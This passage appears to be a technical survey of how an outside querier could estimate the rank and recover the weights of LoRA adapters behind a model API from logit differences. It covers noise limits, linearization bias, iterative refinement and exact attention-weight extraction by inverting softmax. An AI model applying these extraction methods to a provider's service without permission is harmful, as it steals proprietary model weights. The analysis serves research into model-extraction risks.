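Yao and colleagues built a detector to flag services whose adaptations didn't match any type in its training data. In a test on BERT, it couldn't reliably distinguish services that combined LoRA with a changed output head from services that used LoRA alone, even though the head is the only layer whose changes affect the logits directly.

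## Can the adapter's rank be read from differences between outputs?

A querier who wants to solve for an adapter's weights would benefit from knowing its rank first, because the rank sets the number of unknowns. A rank-64 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about eight times as many unknowns as a rank-8 update. At the output layer, as shown earlier, the matrix D of output differences has the same rank as ΔW once the hidden vectors span the whole space. For an adapter inside the network, the rank of D usually differs from the rank of ΔW, sometimes by thousands.

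### Why the rule fails inside the network

With one-token prompts, only one position matters. To first order, the column of D for input x is then J(x)ΔW h(x). If J were the same for every input, D would equal JΔWH and its rank could not exceed that of ΔW. But J changes with x because the later layers transform ΔW h(x) differently for each input. The rank of D can therefore exceed that of ΔW, even though every ΔW h(x) is a combination of the same r columns of B.

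Two inputs are enough to show the effect. Let ΔW have rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), so its rank is 1, and let both inputs have hidden vectors whose first entry is 1. The adapter then adds (1, 1) to the matrix's output in both cases. Each of the two outputs feeds its own ReLU neuron, and each neuron feeds its own logit. On the first input only the first neuron is on, and on the second input only the second is. This gives

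J(x₁) = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and J(x₂) = [[0, 0], [0, 1]],

so the output differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and D has rank 2. The approximation isn't to blame, because these differences are exact as long as the inactive neuron's input starts below −1. With a hundred neurons, and a hundred inputs that each switch on a different one, a rank-1 update would give D a rank of 100.

The final normalization alone can turn identical changes from a rank-1 adapter into linearly independent ones. Suppose a rank-1 adapter on the last down projection adds (0, 0.1) to the residual stream for two inputs, whose stream vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1). To first order, rescaling a vector to length 1 removes the part of any change that lies along the vector and divides the rest by the vector's length. The changes after normalization are (0, 0.1) and about (−0.035, 0.035), which are linearly independent.

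The model's width limits the rank of D, because every output difference lies in the column space of the shared output matrix. With N inputs and a residual stream of width d, the rank of D is at most the smaller of N and d. This limit is 4,096 for Llama 3 8B. For GPT-2 Small, which has width 768, it is 767 because the model's normalization also subtracts the mean. A rank-1 adapter and a rank-64 adapter could both reach the limit.

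The rank of D can also be lower than the adapter's. If the later layers respond only to the sum of two outputs, as in an earlier example, D has rank 1 even when ΔW has rank 2. The rank of D is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the adapter's rank. The singular values of D may still be informative. Yao and colleagues use the first five as inputs to a classifier that sorts adapters into broad rank ranges.

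### Where the rule still works

The rule holds whenever J is the same for all inputs, such as when only linear layers follow the adapted matrix. *Low-Rank Matrix Recovery from Row-and-Column Affine Measurements* (2015) uses a measurement scheme with this property. With high probability, the matrix of measurements has the same rank as the unknown matrix. When the data are noisy, the paper estimates the rank from the largest ratio between consecutive singular values, much as Carlini and colleagues did to find a model's hidden width. In a transformer, J and h both depend on the prompt, so the querier can't hold one fixed and vary the other.

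The querier can sometimes undo J instead. Suppose the adapter changes only one value matrix in Llama 3 8B, and the service accepts one-token prompts with nothing added. The matrix has 1,024 rows, so J(x) maps 1,024 numbers into a space of 4,096 dimensions. If the columns of J(x) are linearly independent, which the querier can check on the base model, multiplying Δz(x) by the pseudoinverse of J(x) gives ΔW h(x) to first order. The output-layer rule applies to these corrected differences. Fifty prompts would normally be enough to show that an adapter has rank 16, although recovering its weights would take 4,096 prompts. This is a short derivation, not a published result, and the pseudoinverse would magnify any noise in directions where J is weak. The method fails for a matrix with 4,096 rows, because the final normalization always removes one direction.

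### What the space of possible outputs reveals

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta's *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* takes another approach, using the column space of the output matrix, which the paper calls the model's image. By comparing the image at two dates, a customer can draw conclusions about what the provider changed:

| What changed | Interpretation in the paper |
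|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the image | No update |
| The logits but not the image | Hidden prompt change or partial fine-tune |
| The image, by a low-rank amount | LoRA update |
| The image | Full fine-tune |

The table's entry for LoRA covers only an adapter on the output matrix. For that case, the paper suggests trying to write the logits before and after the update as WH and (W + ΔW)H′, where ΔW has low rank. It says detection "may be possible" and leaves an efficient algorithm to future work.

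An adapter in an intermediate layer doesn't change the image, so the paper's scheme can't distinguish it from another kind of partial fine-tune or a new hidden prompt. The ellipsoid that Finlayson and colleagues studied in 2025 is no more useful here, because its shape depends only on the output matrix and the final normalization's parameters, which adapters usually don't change. In the training runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA didn't change the embedding, output or normalization weights, but full fine-tuning did.

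With a public base, the image does give the rank of an adapter on the output matrix, even when other adapters have changed the layers below. Let P be the projector onto the column space of the base's output matrix W0. If h′ is the unknown final vector in the adapted model, then

(I − P)(W0 + ΔW)h′ = (I − P)ΔW h′,

because I − P removes everything W0 can produce. Stacked over many inputs, these vectors normally have exactly the rank of ΔW. The querier can compute the left side without knowing h′. If nothing remains after the projection, the output matrix probably hasn't changed, and the adapter must be deeper in the network. This also follows from simple algebra and is not in the paper.

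### Finding the rank by fitting

For an intermediate adapter, the more general method uses the known J and h. The querier finds the rank-1 update that best predicts the output differences, then the best rank-2 update, and so on, and records the prediction error of each. The estimated rank is the lowest one at which the error falls to the noise level. In the two-neuron example, the rank-1 update with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0) predicts both differences exactly, so the estimated rank is 1, even though D has rank 2.

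Statisticians have worked out when this succeeds at the output layer. Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010), in *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices*, add a fixed penalty for each unit of rank to the squared error of the fit. This amounts to projecting the data onto what the known inputs can explain, then counting the singular values above a threshold. If each answer has an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation σ, the largest singular value produced by noise alone averages at most σ(√n + √q), where n is here the number of outputs and q the number of linearly independent input vectors. With the threshold set slightly above this level, the method finds the right rank with high probability if the weakest component of the true effect is more than twice the threshold.

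For an output layer the size of Llama 3 8B's, the sum of the two square roots is about 422, so an error of 0.003 per logit, typical of rounding to two decimal places, gives a noise level of about 1.3. Sending more prompts strengthens each component's effect, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of prompts, but doesn't raise the noise level once the hidden vectors span the whole space. Weaker components therefore gradually become visible.

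Bunea and colleagues also found that minimizing the nuclear norm, one of the standard ways to solve for the update, tends to give too high a rank. They offer a correction. Without it, the rank of an update recovered this way isn't a reliable estimate of the adapter's rank.

There is less theory for adapters inside the network. *Rank penalized estimators for high-dimensional matrices* (2011) applies a rank penalty to general linear measurements, which include J(x)ΔW h(x). But *Low solution rank of the matrix LASSO under RIP* (2024) points out that the known rank-recovery results for problems like the output-layer one depend on the special structure of those problems. The querier would have to test the method on the base model by adding adapters of known rank and checking whether the fit recovers their ranks.

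As with recovering the weights, a good fit is no evidence of the true rank if the update has more free parameters than there are equations. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in Llama 3 8B, 32 output positions give too few equations to test rank 17, and testing ranks up to 64 takes more than 127 positions. A fit also absorbs some of the noise, which makes the remaining error look too small, so the querier should measure that error on prompts left out of the fit.

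### Why noise allows only a lower bound

Noise hides weak components. In *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) simulated a 128 by 128 matrix of rank 4 whose components had strengths of 30, 18, 12 and 8.5, and added independent noise of standard deviation 1 to every entry. Their test always found the two strongest components, but found the third only 35 per cent of the time and the fourth 2 per cent. On average it reported a rank of 2.3.

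More precise outputs would reveal more components, but no finite precision can rule out further ones, because an arbitrarily small change can turn a rank-1 matrix into one of full rank. Noisy outputs can therefore show that an adapter has rank at least 5, for example, but not that its rank is exactly 5. Lopes (2012) proves the corresponding result for vectors in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, where no continuous measure can give a useful upper limit on the number of nonzero entries.

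Lopes suggests estimating a continuous substitute for the rank. For a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, this is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the rank if all the nonzero eigenvalues are the same and is smaller otherwise. For example, a matrix whose nonzero eigenvalues are 3 and 1 has rank 2, but this quantity is 16/10, or 1.6. It can be estimated from a small number of random measurements, however large the matrix is. But the method doesn't apply directly to an adapter, because the adapter's update is generally not symmetric and someone who can send only tokens can't choose random measurements.

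### How linearization error can look like extra rank

Whatever the linearization leaves out stays in the remainder of the fit, and a higher-rank update may absorb some of it.

Suppose the update has rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0, 0), so its rank is 1, and the querier uses two inputs with hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each logit changes by as much as the corresponding output of the matrix, but the second logit also gains the square of the first output's change. The output differences are then (0.2, 0.04) and (0.1, 0.01). A linear fit returns an update with rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.04, 0.01), which has rank 2 and singular values of about 0.227 and 0.009. The second singular value comes only from the squared term, yet it would be well above a noise level of 0.001.

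More accurate answers make this error more visible. To check for it, the querier can fit each candidate through the full base model instead of the linearized one. In this example, the true rank-1 update then reproduces all four numbers exactly. If the extra component is real, a rank-1 update will still leave a remainder. The adapter's rank can also appear higher than it is if the served base model differs from the public one, for example because the provider rounded its weights. Running the full model won't remove that error.

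### Nominal and actual rank

Even a perfect method would find only the actual rank of ΔW, not the nominal rank r that the provider chose. A provider could pad a rank-8 adapter to rank 64 by adding columns of zeros to B and arbitrary rows to A. If α/r stayed the same, ΔW would not change, so no query would reveal the padding.

Training doesn't usually leave columns of exact zeros. A nominally rank-64 adapter may well have 64 nonzero singular values, most of them tiny. Even someone with the adapter file has to decide which singular values to count, and the rank they get depends on the method they use.

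Ahnouch and Elaachak examined 684 adapted matrices from 26 public adapters for text and speech models. Most of these adapters had a nominal rank of 8 or 16. For each matrix, they compared the singular values of the update with those of 999 randomized copies, made by shuffling the entries of the factors. They counted a component if its singular value was unusually large relative to the copies, after a standard correction for testing many components. The median count was one component per matrix. A common alternative, keeping enough components to account for 95 per cent of the sum of squared singular values, gave a median of three.

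Four of the adapters were versions of the same model, RoBERTa-large, trained on the same task at different nominal ranks:

| Nominal rank | Median number of components counted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 |
| 64 | 2.5 |

The zero shows that this count isn't the algebraic rank, since any rank-1 adapter that changes the model has exactly one component. Shuffling the entries of a single column and a single row doesn't change their lengths, so it can't change the update's only singular value. The test therefore can't distinguish this adapter from its shuffled copies, which fits the reported p-value of 1. More generally, the test might miss r equally strong components at right angles to one another, even if all of them affected the model. The results are good evidence that trained adapters concentrate in a few directions, but they don't show that the other directions are unused.

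They checked behaviour on only 24 examples, all from a text-reasoning task. The full adapter got 18 right, and so did a version cut down to the components their test had selected, about 13 per cent of its rank. A version that kept 95 per cent of the squared singular values got 16 right. With so few examples, the difference could easily be chance.

### What a random matrix would score

The choice of measure matters just as much for updates that aren't low-rank by design. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned all the parameters of two small language models on instructions, Wikipedia articles, code and text with shuffled words. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initializations of the same model.

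When Altaf counted singular values at least 1 per cent as large as the largest, the instruction-tuning update to Qwen2.5-0.5B had 97 per cent of full rank, compared with 99.6 per cent for pure noise. The high figure for the update doesn't show that training changed the weights equally in almost every direction. With a cutoff of 10 per cent, the figures were 79 per cent for the update and 96 per cent for noise.

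The result was very different for stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1. The update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Its strongest direction held 4.2 per cent of the squared size, compared with 0.6 per cent for noise. The update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, and the 1 per cent cutoff counted nearly all of the tail. Thirteen pairs of publicly released models, with up to 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

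These percentages don't apply to LoRA, whose updates can't exceed rank r. But a querier who recovers an update needs a similar comparison. A rank-16 fit returns a rank-16 matrix even from pure noise, so the querier should compare the recovered update's singular values with those the same fit would produce if there were no adapter.

Altaf's work also shows how rounding in storage can obscure the adapter's rank. Many models store weights in bf16, a format with only 8 significant bits. In Altaf's first runs, which kept the weights in bf16 during training, between 77 and 98 per cent of the weights never changed because the updates were too small to survive rounding. Similar rounding could occur when a provider merges an adapter into the base and saves the result in bf16. The served matrix would then differ from the base by ΔW plus a rounding error, and that sum could have nearly full rank. LoRA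 updates may be especially vulnerable because they are small. In one comparison in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), LoRA training moved the weights about 1/250 as much as full fine-tuning did over the same 256 steps.

### The rank that affects the outputs

A component of ΔW with a large singular value may affect the outputs less than one with a small singular value. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) analyses this for an adapter on the query matrix of one attention head. The error from using a lower-rank adapter depends on the singular values of a weighted version of ΔW. The weighting reflects how often the task's inputs point in each direction and how strongly the keys respond to each direction of the matrix's output. Components that the inputs never activate do not affect the error.

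For example, suppose an update has singular values 3 and 1, and the prompts have a strength of 0.01 along the input direction of the larger component but 1 along that of the smaller one. If the later layers affect both components equally, their effects on the outputs are 0.03 and 1. With a noise level of 0.1, the querier finds only the component with the smaller singular value. Someone with the adapter file who kept only the larger component would also report rank 1, but for a different direction.

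Softmax can lower the apparent rank further. Once attention puts nearly all its weight on one token, raising that token's score has almost no effect. Conangla Planes constructs cases in which a lower-rank update matches the attention pattern as closely as desired, even though matching the scores would take a higher rank. Someone who sees only the results of such attention could therefore fit the data with too low a rank. The missing components would be easier to detect with prompts that spread the base model's attention over several tokens.

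## How much does nonlinearity spoil the linear solution?

The first-order equations omit terms that grow faster than the update. These terms have little effect if the update is small enough, but otherwise they bias the querier's estimate, and sending more queries doesn't correct the bias. Repeating the linear calculation around a better estimate can remove the bias, but it can also lead to the wrong update.

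### The next term in the expansion

For a single position, the expansion continues as

Δz = J ΔW h + ½ H[ΔW h, ΔW h] + …,

where H holds the second derivatives of the logits with respect to the matrix's output. For each logit, the new term adds up products of two entries of ΔW h, each multiplied by a second derivative. With longer prompts, there is such a term for every pair of positions. The querier can compute H from the base model, just like J, but H multiplies products of unknowns, so the equations are no longer linear. Doubling the adapter doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

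The softmax in attention is one source of this curvature. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives the first 90 per cent. If an adapter raises the first token's score by 1, the linear prediction is a rise of 0.09 in that token's weight. The actual rise is 0.061, because the weight flattens out as it approaches 1. From an even split, the linear prediction is 0.25 and the actual rise is 0.231, a much smaller relative error.

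Normalization also adds second-order terms. Suppose the adapter adds (0.1, 0.1) to a residual stream vector (1, 0). The first-order prediction for the change after normalization is (0, 0.1), which again omits the part along the vector. The exact change is about (−0.004, 0.091). The second entry is below 0.1 because the adapter also made the vector longer before the rescaling. The second-order term therefore contains some information about the part along the vector, although the signal is weak.

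Products are a third source of nonlinearity. Each feed-forward layer in a Llama model multiplies pairs of numbers, one of which has passed through an activation function. If an earlier adapter raises both numbers in a pair from 1 to 1.1, the product is 1.21, while the linear prediction is 1.2. Updates in different layers also multiply, as do updates to the query and key matrices of one head. If ten layers each amplified a signal by 10 per cent, it would grow by 159 per cent, while the linear prediction is 100 per cent. Real updates rarely all push in the same direction, so the error is usually smaller.

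ReLU behaves differently because it is linear on each side of zero, so the linear prediction is exact until a neuron switches on or off. For example, if a neuron's input is −0.1 in the base model and an adapter raises it by 0.3, the linear prediction is that the output stays at 0, but the actual output is 0.2.

### Why more queries don't remove the bias

Suppose the update is a single number w, with a true value of 0.2, and the later layers turn a change u in the matrix's output into a logit change of u + ½u². A prompt with hidden input h then gives

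Δz = wh + ½(wh)².

With h = 1, the logit changes by 0.22, and the linear estimate of w is 0.22. With h = 2, the logit changes by 0.48, and the estimate is 0.24. A least-squares fit to both gives 0.236. Sending each prompt a thousand times would give 0.236 again, because the error from nonlinearity is the same every time and doesn't average out as independent random errors would.

A different mix of prompts can change the bias. With h = 1 and h = −1, the logit changes are 0.22 and −0.18, and the fit gives exactly 0.2 because the squared terms cancel. Someone who can send only tokens can't normally arrange such pairs. But if the curvature has different signs on different prompts, some of the bias may cancel by chance.

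With many unknowns, the linear fit splits the second-order effect into two parts. One part doesn't match the first-order effect of any update, so it stays in the residual, where the querier can see that something is wrong. The other part exactly matches the first-order effect of a different update, so it shifts the estimate without changing the residual.

Nonlinearity distorts the estimate most in the weak directions described earlier. Suppose the update has a component of 0.1 along a direction of strength 0.01, so it changes the answers by 0.001. A second-order effect of 0.001 in the same combination of answers would either double the estimated component or cancel it, depending on its sign. If the strong directions change the answers by about 0.1, an approximation accurate to 1 per cent of the total effect could still be off by 0.001, which would make the estimates in the weak directions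 useless.

### A scaling test for someone who holds the adapter

A researcher who has the adapter file can measure the problem directly by multiplying ΔW by a factor t, for example by changing α. The first-order effect falls in proportion to t, while the leading error falls as t². In the one-number example with h = 1:

| t | Actual logit change | Linear prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
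| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0202 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

Shrinking the update tenfold makes the error a hundred times smaller. If a real adapter follows this pattern, second-order terms account for most of the error. The row for t = 1 gives the error at the adapter's actual strength, which is the error that matters for recovery. At very small t, rounding hides the pattern, so the calculation should use high-precision arithmetic. In a ReLU network, the error can drop to exactly zero once t is too small to switch any neuron on or off.

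An outside querier can't run this test because the service always applies the adapter at full strength. Changing the prompt is no substitute, since it changes h, J and H together. The querier can run the test on the base model with made-up adapters of a plausible size, but the secret adapter may behave differently.

### Does real fine-tuning stay close to linear?

Researchers first asked this question to understand how training works. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small text model, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight of the tasks consistently showed two signs of linear behaviour: a first-order expansion around the pretrained weights reproduced much of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the model's gradients changed little during training.

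Five tasks consistently did not: three that involved judging how two sentences relate, one that involved sorting questions by type, and one that involved judging the polarity of short phrases. With 16 examples per class, a method that used only the base model's gradients sorted 56 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompts for these tasks (just a colon, for sorting questions) were too unlike the text the model had learned from, so the model had to change more.

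We can learn little from these results about whether anyone could recover the weights. The linearized model passed the first test if it achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement. That may be enough to explain why training succeeds, but recovery depends on the size of each logit change. Suppose the correct answer's lead over its rival rises from −1 to 5 with fine-tuning, but only to 1 in the linearized model. Both models now give the correct answer, but a querier who sees a change of 6 and assumes the model is linear will estimate an update three times too large.

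The amount of nonlinearity also depends on how the provider trained the adapter. On a news-classification task, the gradient-only method matched fine-tuning, but training with the Adam optimizer did not stay linear. The best results came from a learning rate high enough to take the model out of the linear regime, and a querier normally doesn't know the provider's learning rate.

Later theory doesn't settle the question either. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) assumes that the first-order approximation holds and uses it to study how a model's internal features change. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves, under several assumptions, that a sufficiently wide network stays close to its linearization around the pretrained weights, but it doesn't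 establish that a width of 4,096 is enough.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues studied LoRA itself. They add a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance between the trained parameters and their starting values. For training time t, they prove that the outputs of the real and linearized models differ by at most

b(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ), where b = 2L²E(4L′E/λ + 1).

Here L limits how fast the outputs can change as the parameters move, L′ limits how fast the gradients can change, and E is the model's error on the training data before fine-tuning. The proof assumes squared loss and plain gradient descent. The bound grows with training time. It stays above zero even if the model is exactly linear and L′ is 0, because the proof compares a penalized training run of the real model with an unpenalized run of the linearized one. The bound therefore covers the effect of the penalty as well as the effect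 of curvature.

They tested the idea on RoBERTa-base with rank-8 adapters, using one task on grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and one on the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2):

| Task | λ | Distance from starting parameters | Gap between real and linearized outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.960 | 1.47 | 79.67% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.350 | 1.12 | 79.57% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.280 | 1.06 | 74.59% |
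| SST-2 | 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

A moderate penalty brought the two models somewhat closer with almost no loss of accuracy, but the gap shrank much less than a second-order error should. On SST-2, the strongest penalty reduced the distance by a factor of nearly nine. That should reduce a purely second-order error more than seventyfold, but the gap fell by only 39 per cent. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences between the training runs. Also, the linearization is in the factors B and A, so it leaves out the product of their changes, which a querier who solves for ΔW keeps.

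The gaps are large for anyone who needs accurate logits. On SST-2 without the penalty, the divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.54. For a single example with two possible answers, the divergence is about that large when one model gives an answer a 99 per cent probability and the other gives it 55 per cent, even though both would choose that answer.

To support their assumptions, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in the input, at increasing distances from the starting parameters. In one test, the highest estimate rose only from 0.0207 to 0.0211. But the bound depends on how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the parameters. They also say their analysis covers only training with the explicit penalty, and a provider who trains an adapter in the usual way has no reason to add that penalty.

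Zheng and Proutiere warn that in large language models even small parameter changes can significantly change the loss. Overall, the evidence shows that a linear model can often roughly predict a fine-tuned model's performance, but not that it predicts individual logits accurately enough to solve for the weights. Researchers could measure that accuracy directly by running the scaling test on many trained adapters and reporting the error for each prompt as a share of Δz.

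### Reading weight changes through the Jacobian

There is some evidence that the base model's Jacobian can help interpret a weight change that is already known. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B with the public base. Each version had a hidden behaviour, such as bringing up whales, that only certain prompts triggered. The aim was to find words that named the behaviour from the weight change alone.

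For each attention output projection and down projection, they took the four strongest directions in which the weight change could alter the residual stream. The simplest way to turn a direction into words is to apply the final normalization and output matrix to it directly, as if the later layers did nothing. Multiplying the direction by a Jacobian first gives a first-order estimate of what it becomes by the final layer. They averaged this Jacobian over 300 passages of ordinary text, so each layer had one fixed matrix.

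They then ranked 72,558 tokens by how strongly the directions pointed to them. For one of the models trained to mention whales, the best rank of any whale-related word was:

| How they read the directions | Median rank across layers | Rank after combining layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the Jacobian | 48 | 28 |
| Average Jacobian | 7 | 43 |
| Refined Jacobian | 2.5 | 1 |

The average Jacobian improved the median rank in 10 of the 12 settings but rarely improved the combined rank, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The refined version averages the Jacobian separately over eight groups of similar internal states, then combines the averages with weights chosen to make the readings more meaningful. It also computes derivatives with less noise. It beat the direct reading in all 12 settings and put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of them.

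These results suggest that the later layers change a direction's meaning and that a linear map can capture some of the change. But they don't show that a querier could work backwards from the logits to the adapter. Petrowitsch and colleagues had the fine-tuned weights, used only the strongest directions and ignored their sizes. A word can reach the top of the list even if the predicted logits are far off. The best results also came from a map adjusted to give readable words, so it was no longer a plain average of first derivatives.

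### Linearizing again at the new estimate

A querier can reduce the bias by repeating the linear calculation. The method is called Gauss–Newton, and what follows applies its textbook form to this problem. After solving the first set of linear equations, the querier puts the estimated update E into the base model and runs the same prompts. The remaining difference R(x) is the service's logits minus those of the base model with E added. The querier computes a new Jacobian J_E at this point and solves

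R(x) ≈ J_E(x) X h(x)

for a correction X. With longer prompts, the right-hand side is again a sum over positions. Adding X to E gives the next estimate, and the querier repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing. To keep the rank at r, they can restrict X to the tangent space at E and then keep only the r largest singular values of E + X. This takes more computation but no new queries, because every round uses the same answers from the service.

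In the one-number example with h = 1, the first estimate is 0.22. At that value, the full model gives a logit change of 0.2442, which is 0.0242 too high. The slope there is 1.22, so the correction is −0.0242/1.22, or about −0.0198, and the new estimate is 0.20016. A second correction brings the estimate to within about 0.00000001 of the true value, 0.2.

The error shrinks this fast because each round leaves only the error caused by curvature between the current estimate and the true value. For one unknown, if the slope is s and changes at rate C, an error of e becomes about Ce²/(2s), so the error shrinks only if e is less than about 2s/C. With many unknowns, s is roughly the smallest singular value of the derivative matrix D from the tangent-space test. The method converges quickly if the answers are exact, D has full rank on the tangent space at the true update, and the starting point is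 close enough. Weak directions make s small, which magnifies noise and also requires a closer starting point. For example, if C is 1 and s is 0.01, the starting error must be below about 0.02.

Starting from the base model, where E = 0, is sensible because adapters usually make small changes. But we can't tell from the textbook result whether this is close enough for a particular transformer. Taking shorter steps when a full correction worsens the fit makes the method more stable. If the answers are rounded, repeating the correction can remove the bias from linearization but not the error from rounding.

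### How a poor start can lead to the wrong update

In the example, w = −2.2 also gives a logit change of exactly 0.22 when h = 1, since −2.2 + ½(2.2)² = 0.22. A querier whose initial guess is below −1 will end up at −2.2 instead of 0.2, and can't detect the mistake from that answer alone. A new prompt with h = 2 exposes it, because w = −2.2 predicts a change of 5.28 and the service returns 0.48.

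Adding the second prompt to the fit rules out −2.2, but some starting points still lead to a wrong answer. If the querier starts at −1, the method settles near −1.22. It misses the first answer by about 0.70 and the second by 0.05, yet any small change to w increases the total squared error. This local minimum is easier to detect than −2.2 because the fit is poor. A querier should therefore try several starting points and test each result on prompts left out of the fit.

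Fitting an adapter to the service's logits is a form of LoRA training with the logits as targets, so results about when LoRA training finds the best fit apply to the querier's search if their assumptions hold. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, study this without linearizing the model. They assume that the best update has a rank r* no higher than the rank r used in training. They also bound the loss's curvature around the best update, from below by α and from above by β. This α is not LoRA's scaling constant.

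If β is less than 2α, training within the region studied can settle only at a best fit. This result includes the earlier one by Jang and colleagues for linearized models, where a small perturbation of the loss makes the condition hold. In the more realistic case where β is larger, training can also settle at a false solution, but that solution must use all r available ranks, and its smallest singular value must be at least 2α/β times its r*-th largest.

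For RoBERTa-base on the same sentiment task, Kim and colleagues estimated that β was 8 times α at rank 8, 19 times at rank 16 and 321 times at rank 32. At rank 64, α was negative, so the theorem no longer applied. The estimates came from 1,000 random samples, which can miss the worst cases, so the true values may be less favourable. At rank 8, training from zero found a good low-rank solution. Training from a large random start got stuck at a solution with high rank, large weights and poor accuracy on new examples, but training from smaller random starts did not.

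This supports starting from the base model, but the theorem is less useful for checking whether a recovered adapter is correct. A false solution can be recognized by its high rank only if the fitted rank r is higher than the true rank r*. If a querier correctly fits exactly r* components, rank can't reveal a false solution, because the true update also has rank r. Fitting with a higher r makes the check possible, but it adds unknowns and so requires more equations.

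The theorem also assumes much of what the querier needs to establish. If α is above zero, no second update of rank r or less within the region can fit exact answers perfectly, because a perfect fit has zero gradient and the assumption allows only one such point. In GPT-2, normalization removes the effect of some rank-1 changes to an attention output projection. A fit with one spare rank can therefore move away from the true update without changing any answer, so α can't be above zero in that case.

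## Can internal weights be recovered exactly without linearizing?

The linear method approximates the network and then corrects the approximation. For some components, an attacker can instead undo the nonlinear step exactly. Several papers from 2026 do this for attention or feed-forward layers. The attacker in these papers has a harder task than the querier in that they must recover all of a component's weights without a public base model. But the task is also much easier in another way, because the attacker can usually feed any vectors into the component and see that component's output.

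### Undoing softmax with two tokens

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* studies a single attention head that takes a sequence of d-dimensional token vectors and returns one number. The head uses a vector v to compute a value vᵀx for each token x, then outputs a weighted average of these values. The weights in this average are the softmax of the scores qᵀMx, where q is the last token and M = W_QᵀW_K is the head's score matrix.

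If the sequence is just q, its weight is 1 and the output is vᵀq. Sending each of the d coordinate vectors in turn therefore reveals v. The attacker next sends two tokens, q + a followed by q. Their scores differ by qᵀMa. With only two scores, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) of their difference s. If p is the weight on the first token, the output is vᵀq + p·vᵀa. The attacker knows every term except p, solves for it, and inverts the sigmoid:

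qᵀMa = ln(p/(1 − p)).

This is an exact linear equation for M.

For example, suppose one-token queries have shown that v = (1, 2). The attacker sends (1, 1) followed by (1, 0), so q = (1, 0) and a = (0, 1), and gets back 1.538. Since the output is 1 + 2p, p is 0.269, and ln(0.269/0.731) is −1. The entry of M in the first row and second column is therefore −1. Each further query gives another equation, so d² + d queries recover both v and M. The method fails only if v is zero, and then the head always outputs zero and M has no effect.

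M often has low rank. For example, a head of width 128 in a model of width 4,096 gives a score matrix of rank at most 128. If the attacker draws q and a at random, each query gives one of the random rank-one measurements described earlier, and a number of queries proportional to rd is enough to recover a matrix of rank r. If the base model is public, the attacker could lower the rank further by computing qᵀM₀a for the base's score matrix M₀ and subtracting it, which leaves a measurement of M − M₀. If the adapter changes only the query matrix, M − M₀ has at most the adapter's rank. At rank 16, it has 130,816 free parameters, about an eighth as many as a general matrix of rank 128.

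Inverting the sigmoid greatly magnifies errors in the answers when the score difference is large. Score differences of 10 and 11 give weights of 0.99995 and 0.99998, which both round to 1.0000 at four decimal places. The paper therefore scales the tokens to keep the score difference between −½ and ½, where inversion magnifies an error at most fivefold. The number of queries still grows as d², and the accuracy needed grows only polynomially with d, but the constants are demanding. For a width of 4,096, a score matrix of size 10, a smallest nonzero entry of 0.01 in v, and a target error of 0.1 for the whole matrix, the proof requires answers accurate to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. That accuracy is sufficient, but coarser answers might also work.

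The paper extends the method to a head followed by a ReLU feed-forward layer without constant terms. Reversing the sign of every token reverses the sign of the head's output but leaves the attention scores unchanged, because each score multiplies two tokens. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, subtracting the model's outputs for the two sequences removes the ReLU and leaves the answer a lone attention head would give. This requires two queries instead of one.

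### Several heads at once

With more than one head, the outputs may not determine the weights uniquely. The paper's proof uses heads that all have the same score matrix, so they compute the same attention weights on any given sequence, and the output depends only on the sum of their value vectors. For instance, if two such heads have value vectors 3b and b, changing both to 2b leaves every output unchanged.

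The ambiguity disappears if the target is that sum. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) merges heads that have the same score matrix by adding their value vectors, then drops any merged head whose sum is zero. It proves that exact outputs on all three-token sequences determine this merged form, up to the order of the heads.

Their recovery method has to separate the heads, because each answer is a sum over all of them. It sends one token q + a followed by m copies of q and subtracts the answer to q alone. In head j, let rⱼ be the exponential of the score difference qᵀMⱼa. The changed token then gets weight rⱼ/(m + rⱼ), and the result is

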